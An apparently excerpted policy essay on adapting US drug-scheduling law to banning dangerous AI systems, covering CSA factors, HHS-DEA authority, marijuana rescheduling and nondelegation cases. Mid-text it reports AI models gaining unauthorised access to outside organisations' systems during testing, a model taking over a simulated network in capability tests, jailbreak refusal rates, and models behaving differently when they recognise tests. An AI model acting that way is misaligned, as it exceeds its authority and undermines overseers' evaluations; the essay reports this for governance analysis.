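| 2. Pharmacological effect | Dangerous abilities found in capability evaluations with safeguards off | Yes, once there is a model to test |
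| 3. State of scientific knowledge | How well researchers understand the system and how far they trust the tests | Yes |
| 4. History and current pattern of abuse | Reports of misuse, and of the system acting without authorisation | Only incidents during development and testing |
| 5. Scope, duration and significance of abuse | How many people misuse it, for how long and with what damage | No |
| 6. Risk to public health | Risk to public safety, infrastructure and human control of AI | Only as a forecast |
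| 7. Dependence | None | Not applicable |
| 8. Immediate precursor (rough match) | A partly trained model that needs little more work to become a listed one | Yes, from training records |

Dependence has no useful counterpart for AI because it doesn't indicate how dangerous a model is. Some people's attachment to companion chatbots has no bearing on whether a model can attack a power grid. Businesses can also come to rely on a model, which makes a ban more expensive and is a reason to decide early whether to impose one, but it doesn't make the model more dangerous.

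The Act's scheduling findings would also need counterparts for AI. For "high potential for abuse", a drafter could start from the thresholds that AI companies have written for themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end. Both criteria describe what a model can do, so officials could classify it before anyone used it that way. "Accepted medical use" would become established legitimate use, and "accepted safety under medical supervision" would become proof that the operator's safeguards work.

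### The missing record

The biggest difference between drugs and AI is timing. Factors 4 and 5 concern a drug's record of abuse, and they are also two of the three factors that the DEA must consider for an emergency order. The agency gave notice that it would list bromazolam only after forensic laboratories had reported the drug thousands of times. Each of those reports may reflect harm to somebody, but the country could survive the wait. A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before there is any record of harm, because the first serious incident could be a catastrophe.

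The 1966 rule partly solves this problem by letting officials infer a new drug's potential for abuse from a similar drug. The court in the MDMA case upheld the finding of a high potential for abuse because MDMA closely resembled MDA and other drugs already in the top two schedules. An AI agency could reason the same way from a listed model to its more capable successor. It would still need another basis for the first listing, and the inference is weaker if a new system has abilities that no earlier one had.

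Even incidents before release can be hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered in August while preparing files for an outside evaluator. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Hospitals, poison centres and police laboratories collect evidence about drugs independently of the people who make them, whereas in these cases the developer held the evidence.

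Slow evaluation would make the gap worse. HHS took almost eleven months to evaluate marijuana after President Biden asked for a review. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the tasks that the best models can complete would become about five times longer in the time HHS took to evaluate marijuana.

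### Applying the table to GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, is a good test case because officials have unusually clear evidence of what it can do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 2026) describes an exercise in which models tried to take over a simulated company network. The network's designers had analysed likely threats, had its security reviewed and left no deliberate way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

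Progress had been quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's much easier test network, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

On factor 2, the evidence of a dangerous ability is strong, with some qualifications. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no human defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. Results for the closely related GPT-6 Astra are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes attacks on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top "Elite" category. An agency would probably still find a high potential for abuse. AISI considers its result consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

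Factor 6 supports the same conclusion, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. The tests measure what the model can do, so they provide no evidence on factors 4 and 5, which concern how criminals have used it. Officials would need reports from OpenAI, victims and the police to assess those two factors.

On safety under supervision, OpenAI reported before releasing the first Astra model that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5% is a high failure rate if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, ten would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers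 risky. An agency would need to know how often the refusals, monitoring and account limits together fail to stop an attacker.

The remaining criterion is accepted use. Customers use general-purpose models for programming, research and office work, and hacking ability also has lawful uses. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's science department and its cyber security centre, describes weekly sessions in which officials used frontier models to look for flaws in the government's public code. GPT-6.2 Astra would comfortably pass a test modelled on that of HHS, requiring widespread legitimate use and credible evidence of benefit. It could not then go in the equivalent of Schedule I, however easily it broke into the test network. It would fit more naturally in Schedule II, where the CSA allows for a use "with severe restrictions".

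A test modelled on the DEA's five parts would probably give the opposite result. OpenAI could show that Astra's weights are fixed and reproducible, but it would also need controlled trials of Astra itself, and a newer model would probably replace it before the trials finished. Nearly every frontier model would be placed in Schedule I, including many that are much less dangerous than Astra. No legislature is likely to accept that, so an AI law would almost certainly use the lenient test, which exempts the most popular systems from a ban.

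A drug's popularity could support either stricter or looser scheduling. The DEA treated marijuana's popularity as proof of a high potential for abuse, while HHS treated its widespread medical use as evidence that this use was accepted. An AI statute should specify whether popularity counts for or against restricting a system, or officials will be able to use it to support whatever they already want to do.

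### Applying it to a stronger system that nobody has released

Developers already use some of their best models only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Suppose a developer trains a far stronger model, able to outperform the best human scientists in most fields, and uses it only inside the company.

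For a new AI system, there is no evidence on factor 5 (the scope, duration and significance of abuse), and the only evidence on factor 4 (the history and current pattern of abuse) is whatever incidents the developer has noticed. The evidence on dangerous abilities comes from the developer's own tests, unless it has let outsiders test the system. Potential for abuse and risk to the public are forecasts. Under the CSA's logic, the system would go into the strictest schedule because it has no established use.

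Supporters of a ban would welcome that result, but it would not last. After six months inside the company, the system might have designed a promising cancer drug, which would give the developer credible evidence of a valuable use. More capable systems would produce better evidence, so the case for moving a superintelligence out of Schedule I would be very strong even if nobody knew how to control it.

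A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to drop the condition that a system has no accepted use. The safety finding is a better basis. Officials could list a system if it had a high potential for catastrophic harm and there was no accepted method of keeping it under human control. The DEA regards the equivalent finding for drugs as redundant, but in an AI law it would be the main criterion. Officials could still consider usefulness when setting the conditions of access to less dangerous systems.

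### How good the evidence would be

The CSA requires substantial evidence in a public record, and AI evidence often falls short. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims. The three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

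This review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. An agency working from the public version could have reached a more favourable view than the evidence justified.

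METR had much more access for two studies, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways. A scheduling hearing would need some way to use such material without publishing it, perhaps by letting the judge and cleared experts see it in private. Otherwise the agency would have to defend its order in court without its best evidence.

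Randomised trials are the kind of evidence the DEA requires for medical use, and researchers have run at least one on a dangerous use of AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices on a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed the tasks. This is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, and an agency should count it against listing them. But a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and it doesn't show how much the models would help a trained biologist. The results were also published in February 2026 and covered models from mid-2025, so they reveal little about the systems an agency would be considering now.

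Cheaper tests, such as benchmarks, can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score doesn't prove that the ability is absent. The testers may have used the wrong tools or given the model too little time. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own assessment, along with the chance that abilities will change suddenly as models grow. High scores can also mislead. DSIT and NCSC caution that a good benchmark result does not necessarily carry over to finding and fixing real flaws.

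To list a system, officials have to show that it is dangerous rather than certify that it is safe, so one convincing demonstration is enough. AISI watched GPT-6.2 Astra take over the network 12 times, and it did not have to prove anything about what the model cannot do.

This reply works for adding a system to the list, but it doesn't help a developer who wants a milder schedule or an exemption for a hosted version, because then someone has to show that the danger is absent or under control. The law could put that burden on the developer, as the FDA does with the maker of a new medicine. The burden would be heavy for a system much stronger than today's, since METR thought Anthropic's models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to be very dangerous.

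## Who decides: the scientific agency or the enforcement agency

Good evidence about a drug or an AI system has little effect if the official who signs the order can ignore it. For drugs, HHS evaluates the substance and the Attorney General, usually acting through the DEA, makes the rule. One sentence in section 811(b) of the Act determines how much of HHS's evaluation the Attorney General must accept, and government lawyers, courts and scholars still disagree about what that sentence means.

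### A veto, a binding finding and advice

Under the Controlled Substances Act, HHS's recommendations on scientific and medical matters "shall be binding on the Attorney General." If HHS recommends against controlling a drug, the Attorney General may not control it.

HHS can therefore stop the DEA from scheduling a drug by recommending against control, but it cannot order the DEA to schedule one.

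A binding finding is weaker because it settles a fact but leaves the DEA to decide what follows. If HHS finds that a drug causes only mild dependence, the DEA can't use Schedule II, which requires a risk of severe dependence, but it can still choose a less restrictive schedule or do nothing. Advice is weaker still, since the DEA only has to ask for it and can reject it.

Courts and agencies widely accept HHS's veto, but they disagree about whether its other conclusions are binding or advisory, and about how long any binding effect lasts.

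The law professor Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, traces the sentence to a 1970 dispute. The Nixon administration's draft gave the Attorney General sole power to schedule drugs, and the Senate's version added only a requirement that he ask health officials for advice. Doctors and researchers objected. A pharmacologist at Boston University warned that scientists would find many Schedule I substances almost impossible to obtain, and the chair of the American Medical Association's committee on drug dependence wanted health officials to make the final decision on scientific and medical questions. The House rewrote the bill, and its version became law. Marks argues that treating the findings as optional defeats the purpose of that change.

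The legislative history is less clear about how far the health secretary's power extends. Representative Rogers, presenting the bill to the House, said the secretary would have a veto over classifying a drug or moving it to a higher schedule. His statement describes a safeguard against too much control, and gives less support to the view that HHS could force the Attorney General to loosen a control or impose a new one.

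Courts have been inconsistent about whether HHS's recommendations bind the DEA. In the 1987 MDMA case, a federal appeals court treated the DEA as free to reject them. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court wrote that they bind the Attorney General on scientific and medical matters. But that case was about assisted suicide, so the justices did not have to decide how the rule works in a scheduling dispute.

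In practice the two agencies almost never openly disagree. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the DEA had aligned with HHS in all 84 cases that reached a final decision, according to Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*. This does not show which agency was leading. Marks says HHS frequently adopts the DEA's findings and proposals, which would produce the same agreement. The count also leaves out unfinished cases, where serious disagreement would be most likely. HHS does sometimes resist, as in 2018, when its Assistant Secretary for Health warned the DEA that scheduling kratom would hurt research.

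### Marijuana from 2022 to 2025

The law's division of authority between HHS and the DEA was harder to apply to marijuana than to any other drug, because the two agencies used different tests for accepted medical use. President Biden asked for a review of marijuana's scheduling in October 2022, and HHS recommended Schedule III on 29 August 2023.

HHS's recommendation on marijuana combined measurements with judgement. According to its findings in the Federal Register, HHS compared drugs by hospital visits, poison-centre calls and overdose deaths. Marijuana ranked near the bottom on many measures, but the rankings varied between databases and often did not match the drugs' existing schedules, so HHS weighed all the evidence together. Counting overdose deaths is a scientific matter, but whether a drug that many people abuse, mostly without serious results, belongs in Schedule III also depends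 on how much harm officials will tolerate.

In April 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which settles legal disputes between agencies, issued an opinion on how far HHS could bind the DEA. By Marks's account, the office concluded that a scheduling recommendation binds the DEA only when HHS advises against controlling the drug at all. HHS's scientific and medical findings bind the DEA when it proposes a rule and receive "significant deference" when it makes the final decision, according to *Presidential Executive Order to Reschedule Marijuana*, a guide from Ohio State University's Drug Enforcement and Policy Center. HHS had argued that its recommendations bind the DEA throughout the rulemaking. The DEA had held the narrower view since at least 2011, when it applied that view in a rule on the muscle relaxant carisoprodol.

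The lawyers also concluded that HHS's view on accepted medical use does not bind the DEA, because section 811(b) doesn't mention that finding. This is a large exception, because the DEA treats the finding as decisive. HHS still prevailed on the issue because the same opinion approved its test for accepted medical use.

An enforcement agency may be a poor advocate for relaxing its own controls. In May 2024 the Attorney General proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III, and the DEA then had to defend the proposal at a hearing. Two of the 25 participants it chose, Village Farms International and Hemp for Victory, asked the judge to remove the agency as the rule's advocate. They alleged improper private contacts between DEA officials and Kevin Sabet of Smart Approaches to Marijuana, a group that opposes rescheduling. The judge refused but let them appeal, and on 13 January 2025 cancelled the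 hearing, which was due to start eight days later.

The rescheduling rule made no progress for eleven months, until President Trump issued an executive order on 18 December 2025 to speed it up. According to *Petition for Review of Final Agency Action* (2026), New Directions Addiction Recovery Services' legal challenge to the agency action that followed, Trump called rescheduling a matter of common sense at the signing and credited Howard Kessler, a friend who campaigns for medical cannabis. The FDA Law Blog (2026) reported that by April Trump was complaining that officials were "slow-walking" the change.

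### The treaty order of April 2026

Days later, the government took a different route when Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed a final order under section 811(d)(1), the treaty provision, on 22 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) announced the order the next day, and it took effect on 28 April. That provision applies when a drug treaty in force in October 1970 requires the United States to control a substance. The Attorney General then picks the schedule "he deems most appropriate" for meeting the obligation, without an HHS evaluation, public comments, a hearing or the usual findings.

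Under the relevant treaty, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, member countries must limit marijuana to medical and scientific purposes, license its producers and require permits for imports and exports.

The order moved only some marijuana:

| Product | Status from 28 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Marijuana, its extracts and plant-derived THC in an FDA-approved medicine | Schedule III |
| The same substances under a state medical marijuana licence | Schedule III |
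| Marijuana outside those two groups, including recreational marijuana | Schedule I |
| Synthetic THC, apart from products already moved | Schedule I |
| Marinol and Syndros, approved medicines that officials had already moved | No change |
| Hemp | Outside the CSA, as before |

The provision for approved medicines seems to cover products that the FDA may approve in future, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). The provision for state licences therefore had most of the immediate effect. Forty states have legalised medical marijuana, and their licensed businesses could now apply to the DEA for registration through a faster process. They could also deduct ordinary business expenses from their federal taxes, a deduction that the tax code denies to sellers of Schedule I and II drugs.

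The order left the industry only partly legal. Companies must still register with the DEA, and selling an unapproved medicine across state lines still breaks a separate food and drug law. But the same plant can now be in Schedule I or III depending on its owner's licence. This resembles the arrangement suggested earlier for AI, with strict controls on a model's weights and milder ones on an approved service that uses them.

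Whether the order is lawful depends partly on what a treaty "requires". Blanche argues that the Single Convention requires some control of marijuana and that Congress let the Attorney General choose the schedule. A 1970 House committee report supports this, as it describes a choice among all five schedules without the normal findings. The DEA had also used the provision in 2018 to put approved medicines containing cannabidiol, a compound from the cannabis plant, in Schedule V.

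The main obstacle is *NORML v. DEA* (1977), in which the federal appeals court in Washington held that the DEA must still ask for HHS's views when more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty. Blanche objected that the judges had relied on legislative history over the statute's plain words, and that HHS had evaluated marijuana anyway. According to *Clearing the Haze* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray's account of the litigation, the challengers argue that the 1977 decision bars the Attorney General from using the treaty provision to put marijuana below Schedule II unless the treaty requires it.

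Blanche helped their case by writing that several schedules would satisfy the treaty, because that would mean the treaty did not require the move to Schedule III. His textual argument is still respectable, because once a treaty requires control of a drug, the statute lets the Attorney General choose the schedule.

New Directions Addiction Recovery Services and the other petitioners say that the government acted without consulting HHS's recommendation. That is hard to reconcile with the order, which summarises HHS's findings at length. Blanche wrote that he was not required to consider the findings but had chosen the option closest to them. However, HHS had evaluated marijuana as a whole, and Blanche added the division by licence. Under the treaty route, HHS's findings were advisory, and they influenced the outcome because the Attorney General agreed with them.

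### The hearing and the lawsuits

The 2024 proposal to move all marijuana to Schedule III remained pending. Blanche replaced the stalled hearing with a new one, which began on 29 June 2026 before a different judge, Derek Julius. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) page includes transcripts for 11 days.

This time the DEA admitted only opponents of the change as outside participants. The government's closing brief asked Julius to "expeditiously recommend" Schedule III, according to *Marijuana Rescheduling* (Hasse, 2026). The brief mentioned the DEA's pharmacologist once, while the opponents' brief cited her 25 times. Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard* reports that a DEA lawyer also told the judge that opponents could not use the hearing to attack HHS's test for medical use. That test had replaced a stricter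 one that the DEA had long defended.

Julius paused the case on 29 September to consider whether to admit the GAO's report, which had found gaps in how the agencies evaluate drugs. In October he refused to reopen the hearing but accepted further briefs, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, the advocacy group that had brought the 1977 case. The parties had filed those briefs by 6 November and were waiting for the judge's recommendation, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). More than four years after Biden's request, the ordinary procedure had not produced a final rule.

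The treaty order drew three legal challenges, which the appeals court in Washington combined. On 9 September the court refused to suspend the order while it considers them, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *DC Circuit keeps marijuana Schedule III order intact amid legal challenge* (2026). One challenger, the drug company MMJ, had spent millions of dollars seeking FDA approval and says the order rewards competitors that ignored federal law. The petitioners also argue that Blanche invented a hybrid schedule by adding quotas and import permits to Schedule III. The government replies that some petitioners have no right to sue because they have suffered no concrete injury, according to Harris Sliwoski's *Medical Marijuana Schedule III Litigation*. If the judges agree, they may never decide how far the treaty provision extends.

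Marijuana businesses are also suing over the restrictions that came with the new status. A Pennsylvania company filed the third such case on 23 November, calling the DEA's rules "procedurally invalid" (Angell, 2026, *DEA's Medical Marijuana Business Restrictions Under Rescheduling*). The next day, opponents of rescheduling filed a brief in their own case that called the order "audacious agency overreach" (Angell, 2026, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*). Skipping the comments and the hearing saved time in April, but it left both sides to make their objections in court.

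### Should the findings bind to the end?

Under the Justice Department's reading, the DEA gives HHS's findings significant deference but can still respond if witnesses expose a mistake or new studies appear. This is a practical advantage because the Act requires the DEA to decide on the record after a hearing, and a hearing on scientific questions would be pointless if the DEA had to accept whatever HHS had already found.

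Marks answers that the statute sets no time limit on HHS's scientific findings. If they bind the DEA only until formal rulemaking begins, they have little force, and law enforcement officials can overrule scientists when the final decision is made. Marks also thinks a separate DEA review of the science wastes money that the agency could spend on its own work. Marks would keep both agencies but limit each to its own expertise, and would have HHS use its powers much more often.

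Marks has the better argument on scientific facts, given the statute's text and the events of 1970. The argument that HHS's choice of schedule also binds the DEA is weaker, because Congress would then hardly have needed a separate clause making a recommendation against control binding. A middle position would let the DEA choose a milder schedule than HHS recommends but not a stricter one. In 1980 a writer on DEA policy described this as the agency's practice. This position fits Rogers's speech well, but it doesn't address the concern that the DEA will be too lenient.

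Lawrence and Pozen would take scheduling away from the DEA altogether, and their point about conflicts of value also raises a problem for Marks. HHS can measure how many patients a drug helps and how many it harms, but it has no scientific method for deciding how many injuries are acceptable for a given amount of pain relief. Making its conclusions binding would therefore sometimes present a value judgement as a fact. This is a reason to involve more people in the decision, as Lawrence and Pozen propose, whichever agency signs the order.

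There is still a good case for giving an enforcement agency some part in scheduling decisions. Police and forensic laboratories see new street drugs early, and they know how dealers obtain them. One reading of the Act, which Marks cites, gives the Attorney General three of the eight factors for this reason: the potential for abuse, its history and pattern, and its scope and significance. An enforcement agency also knows which rules it can enforce. Sharing the decision also lets each agency correct the other, since health officials may overlook trafficking, or police the effects on patients.

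The enforcement agency could supply evidence and object in public without having the final say. The DEA's budget and influence depend partly on how much it has to police, which is a reason for caution about letting it decide which drugs to police. The marijuana case is only modest evidence that this biases the DEA toward stricter control. The DEA rejected petitions to reschedule marijuana for decades, but in 2026 it argued for looser control once the president and the Attorney General wanted it.

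### The same division for AI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, is the obvious American candidate for HHS's role. It could run the capability evaluations and publish the findings, and a department with enforcement powers could then issue the listing order.

Commerce already has such powers, as it showed when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But if Commerce also issued the orders, one cabinet secretary would supervise both the testing and the orders. The CSA avoids this by dividing the work between HHS and the Justice Department, whose heads have equal rank. For AI, Congress could leave testing with CAISI and give the listing power to another department, such as Justice or Homeland Security. It would also have to give CAISI's findings legal force, because the head of a testing centre has much less influence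 than a member of the cabinet.

The statute should then state which of the scientific agency's conclusions bind the enforcement agency. In the British test of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, the finding that the model took over the test network under stated conditions is a measurement, and the enforcement agency should have to accept it. The claim that criminals could do the same to a well-defended company is a prediction, which deserves deference but is open to challenge. Whether the danger justifies taking the model away from its lawful users is a political choice. Because much of the evidence about AI consists of predictions, a rule that makes only scientific facts binding would settle less for AI than it does for drugs.

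Findings about an AI model can also go out of date during a hearing if testers discover that the model can do much more with better tools. CAISI should therefore be able to revise its findings until the final order. If the enforcement department disagreed, it could send the question back with its evidence and ask for another test. This would keep Marks's rule that scientists decide scientific questions, while addressing the Justice Department's concern about new evidence.

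The enforcement department would contribute information that testers don't have, including crime reports, information about stolen weights and an estimate of how many copies it could find. Unlike the DEA, it would probably depend on the testing body for most of its early evidence, because police cannot seize a model that exists only on its developer's servers.

### If the president has already decided

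A president might want to list a model because its maker has fallen out of favour, or to protect a dangerous one because its maker is an ally. The forms of "binding" have very different effects in these two cases.

| Power of the testing body | The president wants the system listed | The president wants it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The department can ignore it | No effect |
| Findings that bind only until a proposed rule | The department must start from the test results but can depart from them later | No effect if nobody proposes a rule |
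| Findings that bind throughout | A court can strike down an order that contradicts them | No effect if nobody proposes a rule |
| Veto | The testing body can stop the listing | The president can press the testing body to use it |
| Duty to list after a specified finding | The department still needs the finding | The department must list the system |

The argument between Marks and the Justice Department therefore matters only after someone has proposed a listing. It would then matter a good deal, because findings that bind throughout the process would prevent officials from exaggerating what a disfavoured model can do. The veto would protect a model that poses little danger even more strongly.

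The CSA's design is weak against a president who prefers to do nothing, because HHS cannot make the DEA act even when it finds that a drug is extremely dangerous. The veto could make things worse for AI, since a single recommendation against control would prevent any enforcement official who disagreed from acting. Congress designed these powers mainly to protect doctors and researchers from overzealous police. A law meant to prevent a catastrophe would also need to require officials to list any system that crosses a stated threshold, with automatic listing if they miss the deadline, as in the GHB law.

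Even that duty depends on an honest finding, and the president appoints the people who supervise the testing. Congress could give the head of the testing body a fixed term and limit the grounds for firing them. The executive branch might challenge these protections in court. In an earlier case brought by MMJ, the Justice Department conceded that the multiple layers of job protection for administrative law judges are unconstitutional, according to New Directions Addiction Recovery Services.

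An AI law would also need to deal with treaties. If it copied section 811(d) and the United States later joined an agreement on dangerous AI, an attorney general could choose a system's legal category without any findings from the testing body. People who want a ban might welcome this shortcut for emergencies, but an attorney general could also use it to loosen a control, as Blanche did under section 811(d), if the treaty left the choice of category open.

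## Whether Congress may let an agency decide what is a crime

When an official lists a drug, making or holding it without authorisation becomes a federal crime that Congress never voted on. An AI law with the same structure would let an official outlaw a company's main product or a file on someone's laptop.

The constitutional objection is based on the nondelegation doctrine. Article I of the Constitution gives the federal government's legislative powers to Congress, and the Supreme Court has concluded that Congress may not delegate them. The doctrine seems to matter most for crimes, because people can go to prison and because the prosecutors belong to the same branch of government as the agency that wrote the rule.

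Since a 1928 tariff case, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may leave decisions to an agency if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. This test is easy to pass. In the 1940s the Court accepted statutes that told agencies to set "fair and equitable" prices and to license broadcasters in the "public interest". It has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much power, both in 1935, according to *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a Harvard Law Review comment.

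### Touby v. United States

The Supreme Court applied this test to drug scheduling in *Touby v. United States* (1991). DEA agents had found a drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, who were making 4-methylaminorex, sold as "Euphoria". The DEA had put the drug in Schedule I by a temporary order in 1987, and prosecutors charged the couple while that order was still in force.

Congress had created the temporary power because ordinary scheduling typically took 6 to 12 months after police identified a new drug, and chemists sold slightly altered versions of banned drugs in the meantime. The Toubys conceded that the standard for a temporary order, "imminent hazard to the public safety", was an intelligible principle, but argued that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's rule creates a crime.

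All nine justices ruled against them. Justice O'Connor's opinion admitted that earlier cases were "not entirely clear" on whether crimes need more guidance, and left the question open. The statute was specific enough either way, because it placed several limits on the Attorney General. An AI statute would need its own:

| Limit the Court relied on | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Officials must find the order necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety | The same finding, with the kinds of hazard defined |
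| They must consider the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope, duration and significance, and the risk to public health | Results of specified capability evaluations, known incidents and the risk to public safety |
| Within those factors, they must consider actual abuse, diversion from lawful channels and secret manufacture or distribution | Evidence of misuse, stolen weights or undeclared training |
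| They must publish 30 days' notice | Public notice, perhaps for a shorter period |
| They must notify HHS and consider its comments | Notice to the testing body and a duty to consider its comments |
| They must make the ordinary findings for the schedule they choose | Findings on catastrophic harm and on the lack of an accepted method of control |

Evidence of actual abuse is the hardest of these to copy for an unreleased system. But the Court relied on the number and detail of the restrictions, and did not hold that the Constitution requires past harm. A statute that named the tests a system must pass or fail could therefore plausibly satisfy the Court.

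The Toubys also complained that the Attorney General could both schedule a drug and prosecute people for making it. They accepted ordinary scheduling because HHS can veto it. The Court answered that the separation of powers concerns the division of power among the three branches, and that the Attorney General and the health secretary both report to the president. Whether to divide AI listing between two departments is therefore largely a policy choice. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, added that due process can still limit how many functions one official combines.

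Their last constitutional argument concerned the statute's provision that a temporary order "is not subject to judicial review". The justices read this as only delaying a direct challenge until the DEA issued a permanent order, a wait of up to 18 months under the 1991 time limits. In the meantime, a defendant could attack the temporary order as a defence to prosecution. Marshall thought the Constitution required that defence.

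The right to challenge a temporary order as a defense to prosecution would help an AI company less than it helped the Toubys. The company would have to break the order and be indicted before it could use that defense. A firm with investors and cloud contracts would almost certainly obey instead, so a mistaken order could last its full term without review by a judge.

### Delegation since Touby

In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General decide whether people convicted of sex offences before its passage had to register. Failure to register was a crime. Four justices, however, showed interest in a stricter test. Justice Gorsuch's dissent would let agencies fill in details and find facts, while Congress made the policy. It distinguished *Touby*, suggesting that the Court in that case had seen the Attorney General's task as essentially fact-finding.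 An AI agency would therefore be safer from legal challenge if its statute required it to determine whether a system can do certain things, rather than how much danger society should accept.

The Supreme Court has not adopted the stricter test. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a six-justice majority upheld the charges that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. Under the test the majority applied, Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has obeyed. The statute met this requirement even though it defines the subsidised service as an "evolving level" that the Commission updates as technology changes, because it fixes the criteria for updates. An AI agency could presumably revise its tests too, if its statute fixed the criteria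 for doing so.

The majority also repeated that an agency needs more guidance when its decisions affect the whole economy than when they concern a narrow technical matter. Banning the most capable AI systems looks more like the first kind of decision. The case was about money, so it did not settle the question about crimes that *Touby* left open.

An agency can also win such a case but end up with less power than it wanted. *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a commentary from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which wanted a stricter nondelegation doctrine, points out that Justice Kagan's majority opinion cited *Loper Bright* while reading the Commission's powers narrowly. A court could uphold an AI statute in the same way, leaving the agency unable to list some of the systems it was worried about.

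The telephone case also matters for outside evaluators. The Commission relies on a private company to estimate costs and revenues, and the Court allowed this because the Commission makes the final decision. But in 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the government may not give a private body unsupervised power. A nonprofit such as METR could therefore test models and recommend a listing, but a government official would have to decide. Congress should also avoid banning whatever OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls "Critical" at any given time, since OpenAI could then change the criminal law for its competitors by editing the framework.

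### The taillight case

In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to answer the question *Touby* left open. The case involved Gregory Pheasant, who was riding a dirt bike on federal land near Reno in 2021 when a dispute with rangers led to an indictment. The one remaining charge was riding at night without a taillight. Congress had made it a crime to break the Interior Secretary's land rules, with a penalty of up to a year in prison, but the Secretary, not Congress, wrote the rule about taillights.

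A trial judge dismissed the charge against Pheasant, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, restored it and refused to apply a stricter test when Congress lets an agency define crimes, according to the Cato Institute's *Pheasant v. United States*, which describes Cato's brief supporting Pheasant. When the full court declined to rehear the case in *United States v. Pheasant*, Judge Bumatay dissented, arguing that Congress cannot delegate the power to define a criminal act.

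On 7 December 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear Pheasant's appeal, according to Raw Story's *Rogue Trump justice turns on colleagues over president's power to make crimes* (2026). Gorsuch, the only dissenter, objected that a cabinet member under the president's control could decide both what is a crime and whom to charge. In June the Court had refused to hear a similar challenge to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) trading programme for refrigerants, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026) reported. Refusing a case sets no precedent, but it suggests that few justices want to change the doctrine soon.

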